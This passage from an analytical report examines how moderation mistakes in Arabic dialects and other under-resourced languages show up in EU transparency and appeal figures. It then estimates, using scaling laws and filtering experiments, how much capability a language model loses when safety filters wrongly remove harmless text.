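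*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) includes interviews with six current or former moderators, which are more useful for explaining errors than for counting them. The moderators received posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect, and one said that most mistakes came from not understanding the language. For example, the same word can mean a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. A TikTok moderator had to judge about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each. Creators in the region noticed that Instagram immediately hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), a phrase people use in prayer and to express joy.

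Moderators' accounts support two of the causes that BSR had suspected at Meta, poor matching of dialects and unreliable training labels. Six moderators are too few to establish how common a mistake is, and those who agree to talk about the job may have had worse experiences than those who don't. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports that 22 experts who build detection tools for the same four languages described problems beyond a shortage of data, including social and political ones.

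### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish transparency reports that include indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible rate of error (Article 15(1)(e)). The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these figures down by official language (Article 42(2)(c)). They must also report at least every six months and say how many moderators they have for each language. The European Commission adopted a common template for the reports in November 2024, and platforms had to start collecting data for it in July 2025.

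This is more than Meta disclosed about Arabic and Hebrew in its progress reports, but the duty covers only automated moderation. If a classifier correctly passes a doubtful Tunisian video to a human, and the human misunderstands it, the mistake doesn't count toward the classifier's error rate. The Act also doesn't specify a formula for that rate, so a platform could report either the share of its removals that were wrong or the false positive rate. If a platform removed 10,000 posts, including 3,000 of a million harmless ones, the first would be 30% and the second 0.3%.

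Figures for small languages will also be less certain. Suppose a platform checked random samples of 5,000 removals in German and 50 in Maltese, and found that 10% were wrong in each. The 95% interval would be about 9% to 11% for German and 4% to 21% for Maltese.

The law requires the language breakdown to cover only official EU languages, which leaves out Arabic, Hebrew, Burmese, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Posts in Tunisian Arabic aren't covered even if they're written in Paris. Many languages spoken by immigrants and minorities within the EU, such as Kurdish and Romani, are also left out. Platforms don't have to give separate figures for dialects of official languages either, so the error rate for Bavarian could be much higher than the one a platform reports for German.

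### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

Platforms also have to report how many moderation decisions they reverse after complaints. The share of appeals that succeed, called the overturn rate, is a tempting measure of error because it needs no extra labelling. But it depends on who appeals. In this hypothetical example, a platform removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
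|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrongful removals that users appeal | 600 | 300 |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 450 | 350 |
| Overturn rate | 57% | 46% |
| Successful appeals per 100 removals | 6 | 3 |
| Harmful posts missed | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The table assumes that every appeal is decided correctly. Language A has a higher overturn rate than language B and twice as many successful appeals, but a third as many wrongful removals. Users' behaviour differs only in how often they appeal wrongful removals, which is 60% of the time in language A and 10% in language B.

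Such differences are plausible. Elswah and colleagues point out that platforms often don't translate their policies, or translate them infrequently, which makes it hard for people to understand or contest a removal. People who believe the platform wants to silence them may also see no point in appealing. After May 2021, Palestinians who hadn't appealed wrongful removals kept the resulting strikes on their accounts, which could make their later posts less visible.

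Appeals reviewers make mistakes too, and their mistakes can make a platform's moderation look more accurate than it is. If the reviewers in language B don't know the dialect and restore only 100 of the 300 harmless posts, the overturn rate falls from 46% to 15%, even though the platform wrongly removed the same number of posts.

Some restrictions never lead to an appeal because the user doesn't know about them. At the time of the 2022 assessment, Meta did not tell people when it showed their posts to fewer users. A TikTok moderator told Elswah about a tag that hides a video from search. One Moroccan influencer said their Instagram stories usually got 20,000 views but barely reached 1,000 when they mentioned Palestine. The influencer couldn't tell whether Instagram had restricted the stories or viewers were less interested. The Digital Services Act now requires platforms to notify EU users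 of such restrictions.

Appeals against removals can't reveal missed harm, because they only cover posts that were removed. In the example, the platform catches 82% of harmful posts in language A and 26% in language B, but neither the overturn rate nor the number of successful appeals reflects this difference. User reports reveal some missed harm, but they are not a reliable count of it. In the Maghreb and East Africa, people organise mass reporting to force platforms to remove posts or accounts, and Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports.

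Random samples of removed and kept posts would avoid these problems. A platform that wanted to keep using appeals could have native speakers check a sample of the removals that nobody contested. In language A, 400 of the 8,950 uncontested removals were wrong, or about 4%. In language B, 2,700 of 9,350 were wrong, or 29%. A sample of 200 from each language would contain, on average, about 9 mistakes in language A and 58 in language B.

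## How much capability does a language lose when harmless text is removed?

When a pretraining filter produces false positives, it removes harmless text, so the model trains on fewer tokens of the language or on fewer topics. This can make the model less accurate at predicting new text in that language, which researchers measure as a higher loss. A higher loss usually means worse results on tasks such as answering questions, though not in proportion. The damage can be smaller if, for instance, the developer has spare text to replace what was removed or the model learns the same thing from another language. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, in English and with other kinds of filter.

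### An estimate from a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, start from a common form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text and an unlimited model. Only the last term depends on the amount of text. If a filter removes a share s of the text, this data term grows by a factor of (1−s)^(−β).

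DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model put β at 0.28 for English. With that value, the C4 blocklist would raise the data term by about 16% for African American English, where it removed 42% of documents, and by about 2% for White-aligned English, where it removed 6.2%. The *Apertus* rule, which drops 5% of documents in each of nine languages, would raise the term by about 1.4%.

The data term is only part of the loss, and it is a much larger part when a language has little text. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimated separate scaling laws for six languages in the MADLAD-400 web corpus. The table applies three of these laws to a billion-parameter model trained once on all the available text in a single language.

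| Language | Tokens available | Data term's share of the loss | Rise in loss if 6.2% is removed | Rise in loss if 42% is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 4% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 40% | 1.0% | 9% |
| Swahili | 770 million | 81% | 1.4% | 12% |

By this estimate, the same removal rate does about ten times as much damage in Swahili as in English, but the exact figures are unreliable. The Swahili law sets E to zero, as if a good enough model could predict Swahili perfectly, which probably exaggerates the data term's share. The English row extrapolates far beyond the amount of text in the experiments.

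The estimate also assumes that the filter removes a random sample of the language's text, but real filters remove more text on some topics than on others. If pages about domestic violence make up 0.1% of a corpus and a filter removes them all, the formula predicts a rise in the data term of about 0.03%, too small to notice, even though the model may no longer be able to tell a woman where to find a shelter.

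Two further assumptions are that the model learns a language only from text in that language and that it reads each text once. Neither holds for most multilingual models.

### What other languages can replace

Longpre and colleagues replace D with a quantity they call effective data, which has three parts:

effective data = S(own text) + Σ τᵢ S(text in related or common languages) + τ S(all other text).

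The function S discounts repeated text, and each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the target language. Across the multilingual training runs, a law based only on the target language's own text explained 70% of the variation in loss, while a law that also counted text in other languages explained 98%. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) reports a similarly close fit from combined transfer between languages, but its additional tests covered only English, French, German and Korean, which all have plenty of text.

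Transfer from other languages can greatly reduce the capability lost to false positives. Suppose text in other languages gives a Swahili model as much effective data as all the Swahili text does. Removing 42% of the Swahili text then reduces the effective data by only 21%, and the data term rises by about 7%, compared with 16% without transfer.

As a model is trained on more languages, a second formula in *ATLAS* multiplies the data term by K^(−0.04), where K is the number of languages. Going from one language to fifty would lower the data term by about 14%, enough to offset almost all of the 16% rise. But the formula also multiplies the model-size term, A/N^α, by K^0.11, which raises that term by 54%, so the developer needs a larger model to benefit. These exponents come from eight languages combined, and transfer varies a lot between language pairs. Languages that share a script help each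 other most, while Urdu and Pashto did badly when paired with any of the others.

A model can probably learn much of a dialect from text in the standard language. It can learn most of the grammar and general knowledge it needs for African American English from other English text, so the 16% is likely far too high for that variety. But it can't learn meanings and expressions that appear only in the dialect from that other text. The same applies to local knowledge in any language. For example, a model can learn what paracetamol does from an English page, but not what people in a Tanzanian village call it.

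### Replacing text and repeating it

The developer of an English model can often replace everything a filter removes. If the developer has a trillion tokens of English and plans to train on 100 billion, removing 42% still leaves 580 billion. The model trains on as much unrepeated text as before, so the formula predicts no rise in loss. The developer of a Swahili model has no spare text and has to repeat what remains after filtering.

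Muennighoff and colleagues measured what repetition costs by training more than 400 models on English text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Differences this small did not show up in the models' performance on tasks. After about 16 passes, further repetition added little. The team summarised this in a formula for the effective data,

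D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is about 15.

We can use this formula to estimate the effect of losing 42% of a language's text when the developer repeats the remaining text until the model has trained on as many tokens as planned. The last column again uses β = 0.28.

| Passes planned before filtering | Passes needed after filtering | Effective data lost | Rise in data term |
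|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 6.9 | 8% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 28 | 26% | 9% |
| 40 | 69 | 38% | 14% |

Removing harmless text reduces capability only slightly until the developer is already repeating the language's text many times in training, which is most likely in the smallest languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that the filtered Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian parts of one web corpus contained only around 100 million tokens each. The formula leaves out overfitting, where a model memorises repeated text and gets worse at predicting other text.

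More recent experiments suggest that text in a small language can be repeated more often during training if the model also learns a large language. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 small models on a limited amount of one kind of text mixed with plentiful English. In the main experiment, the limited text was between 50 million and a billion tokens of German. The best number of passes over the German text rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. The steady supply of new English text delayed overfitting. Results for French and Swahili were similar.

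These results may be too optimistic for real low-resource languages, because a random sample of the German web covers far more topics than a small corpus made up largely of religious text. Larger models also overfit sooner, and the largest in the study had 805 million parameters. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that predictions for a larger model were worst for languages whose text was repeated many times in training. Accounting for repetition reduced the error by 45%. Scaling laws are therefore least reliable for the languages where false positives are likely to do the most harm.

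### Experiments on removing toxic text

The earliest experiments on this question concerned dialects of English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested ways of making an already trained model less toxic, such as further training on non-toxic text. The model became worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities. The team attributed this to toxicity datasets in which harmless features of such text correlate with the toxic label. The experiment shows that labelling errors can damage a model, but it did not test a pretraining filter.

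*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* came closer to answering this question, because one of its methods removed documents with high toxicity scores from C4 before training. Its detoxified models scored better on automatic tests of toxicity but were worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), another team led by Longpre trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered English corpora. Removing toxic text made the models less likely to produce it but lowered their scores on standard benchmarks. Removing low-quality text raised scores, even though it also made the corpus smaller. The results therefore depend on the kind of text removed, not just the amount.

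Filters may do some harm even when they remove text correctly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on different mixtures of clean and toxic English text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first. But they also represented toxicity more distinctly, so the researchers could suppress it afterwards with less damage to the models' other abilities. A developer could use this to argue for weaker filters, but only in languages where the later suppression works, and the experiment didn't test languages other than English.

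*SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, provides some evidence that toxicity filters aren't always to blame when a model handles a variety of a language badly. Its developers measured how well OLMo models predicted sentences containing each slang term, then compared the results with the toxicity and quality scores that filters gave those sentences. Toxicity scores had no significant relationship with the models' performance, but the models did better on terms whose sentences had higher quality scores. The developers suggest that quality filters may have removed more of the slang. But sentences with high quality scores may also resemble ordinary prose, which any model finds easier to predict. Deciding between these explanations would require training models with and without the quality filter.

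### What quality-filter experiments can tell us

Researchers have run experiments of that kind for quality filters in several languages. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports that training on filtered text matched an unfiltered baseline's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with as little as 15% of the training tokens. That figure is how much text the model had trained on when it caught up, not how much the filter kept, so it does not by itself show that a language can lose most of its text and benefit.

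The filter kept 10% of documents in Chinese, German and French, 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish. Messmer and colleagues chose these shares to leave about 70 billion tokens in each language, so every model had enough text. Removing 90% of the German documents did little harm because there was so much German text. In Arabic and Danish, where the filter removed less, the gains were smaller.

The gains would probably not carry over to a safety filter. Messmer and colleagues trained their classifiers to recognise text resembling exam questions, instructions and answers, and the training examples included MMLU itself. The filtered corpora therefore contained more text that helps with such tests. A toxicity filter doesn't select for useful knowledge, so no similar benefit offsets the loss of the harmless text it removes.

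Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues tested stricter filtering in Arabic in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). They trained models with a billion parameters on 103 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 13 tests. They repeated the remaining text ten times when the filter kept 10% of the documents and five times when it kept 20%.

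| Arabic training text | Documents kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no quality filter | – | 37.11% |
| Arabic classifier | 56% | 37.08% |
| Same classifier, different random seed | 56% | 37.34% |
| Arabic classifier with additional examples | 56% | 37.03% |
| Multilingual classifier | 56% | 37.58% |
| Arabic classifier | 20% | 36.52% |
| Arabic classifier | 10% | 36.64% |
| Multilingual classifier | 20% | 37.10% |
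| Multilingual classifier | 10% | 37.00% |

None of the four models trained on only 10% or 20% of the documents beat the unfiltered one. Filtering with the classifier that had additional examples also did slightly worse than no filtering. But changing the random seed alone moved the score by about 0.3 points, and most of the differences from the unfiltered model are smaller than that. Only filtering with the Arabic classifier at 10% and 20% did noticeably worse, by about half a point, and even this difference is uncertain because each result comes from a single run. The experiment suggests that aggressive filtering doesn't help Arabic, but it is weak evidence that such filtering does harm. It also can't separate the effect of repetition from that of losing topics.

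Stricter filtering can still improve a model in a language with enough text. In *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a Vietnamese model did better on knowledge tests when trained on only the best 20% of 93 million documents. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports good results in German from strict filtering and repeated passes over the filtered text, but warns that languages with smaller corpora may behave differently.

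Zhu and colleagues also tested Swahili, which is closer to the languages of interest here. Hand-written cleaning rules had reduced its 1.3 million documents to 0.5 million. A model trained on the cleaned text did better on two tests and worse on two than a model trained on the uncleaned text. This is weak evidence that a small language can safely lose 60% of its documents, because on three of the four tests both models scored between 24% and 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Models that score so close to chance have little room to do worse, so these tests could hardly have detected any damage.

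The amount of training also affects which filter is best. In an English experiment by Sedova and colleagues, a model trained on the top 5% of documents by quality did best early in training, but after about 5 billion tokens a model trained on the top 10% overtook it, because the smaller set had run out of new material. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough training, models trained on the unfiltered pool beat those trained on every filtered version, which kept between 2% and 50% of the pool.

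This finding about volume should also apply to safety filters, because repeating text reduces capability by the same amount whatever the reason other text was removed. Safety filters usually remove much less text than these quality filters, so the loss should be much smaller. The finding doesn't show that developers should keep harmful text, since the tests measured capability and not how often a model produces abusive text.

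### Other reasons for the gap between languages

Models perform worse in low-resource languages for several reasons, and the scaling law gives a rough estimate of their relative effects. The table assumes β = 0.28, one pass through the text and no benefit from training on other languages.

| Change | Rise in data term |
|---|---|
| A safety filter removes 5% of the text | 1.4% |
| A safety filter removes 42% of the text | 16% |
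| The same number of tokens contains half as much text | 21% |
| A language-identification cut-off removes 64% of the text | 33% |
| A language has as many tokens as Swahili instead of English | about 900% |

Scarcity matters far more than anything else in the table. English has about 3,600 times as many tokens in MADLAD-400 as Swahili. Safety filters could explain that difference only if they had removed more than 99.9% of the Swahili text. If a filter had removed 42% of it, restoring that text would bring Swahili to only 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 2.8 trillion in English.

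*FineWeb2* removed 64% of the pages from its Swahili corpus because the language identifier was not confident enough. Many of those pages were probably not in Swahili, so the true loss is smaller than the table suggests. Apertus applied no toxicity filter to Swahili, so false positives can't directly explain any of its weakness in Swahili.

The sources of the text also matter. Zhu and colleagues trained models in six languages with the same budget of 20 billion tokens. Scores on two knowledge tests were still higher in languages with larger web corpora (correlations of 0.92 and 0.85). Scores on a test of everyday cause and effect, which the team used to measure fluency, were not strongly related to corpus size. The team concluded that the text available in smaller languages contains less general knowledge, which would make sense if much of that text comes from a few kinds of site.

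The evidence for this is limited. With six languages, a correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.98. The team had at most 10 billion different Swahili tokens, so the smallest corpus was also repeated the most. ChatGPT translated some of the tests, and a bad translation makes a model look less knowledgeable than it is.

Tokenisation is another possible cause. A vocabulary shared by hundreds of languages may split a Swahili word into more tokens than an English one, so a fixed number of tokens would contain less Swahili text. If it contained half as much, the effect would be slightly larger than removing 42% of the text. Longpre and colleagues found that models with a multilingual vocabulary need more computing power to reach the same loss. But the extra computing power needed for a multilingual vocabulary and multilingual training combined was greatest in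 English, so their results don't suggest that tokenisation explains why smaller languages lag behind.

Based on the comparison in the table, safety filters probably do not cause much of the average gap, but false positives could still matter a lot for particular topics and dialects.

### Comparing a safety filter with random removal

To find out what a safety filter costs a language, a researcher could train three models that differ only in their training text:

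1. The first model trains on the unfiltered text.
2. The second trains on the text that the safety filter keeps.
3. The third trains on text from which the researcher has removed the same number of tokens at random.

All three models are trained on the same total number of tokens, and the second and third repeat their text equally often. The difference between the first and third models shows the effect of having less text, while the difference between the second and third shows the effect of removing the specific texts the filter selected. If the second model is worse than the third at answering health questions, for example, the filter has removed text that was more useful than average for those questions.

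This comparison still combines the effects of false positives and correct removals. A fourth model could separate them if it were trained with the harmless documents put back. Native speakers, or a better classifier they had checked, would identify those documents. Any improvement over the second model, beyond what the same amount of random text would bring, would be due to restoring the false positives.

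Turki and colleagues used part of this design. They trained their unfiltered model on a random sample with the same total number of tokens as the filtered models. But in the strictest Arabic runs, the filtered models trained on the same documents ten times, and the unfiltered model did not. A full control would also have repeated a random 10% of the documents ten times.

The researcher also has to set aside the test text before filtering. If the test text is filtered too, it will contain few of the topics and expressions that the filter removes, and the filtered model will look better than it is. Besides measuring average loss, the researcher should separately test dialects and subjects close to the filter's targets, such as sexual health or news about violence. The researcher should also measure how often each model produces abuse in the language and how well it recognises abuse, since the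 filter's benefits matter as well as the capability it removes.

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a researcher needs about six runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. A filter that removes 5% of the text would probably change average scores by less than half a point, so the separate tests by topic and dialect are more likely to detect an effect.

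The Apertus developers already have toxicity scores for web documents in nine languages, so they could create the filtered and random versions of each corpus without much extra work. None of the nine is a low-resource language, but a researcher could limit the Polish corpus to 100 million tokens, as Sedova and colleagues did with German, and test whether filtering causes a greater loss of capability as text becomes scarcer. For a language such as Hausa, the researcher would first need a toxicity classifier and native speakers to check what it removes.
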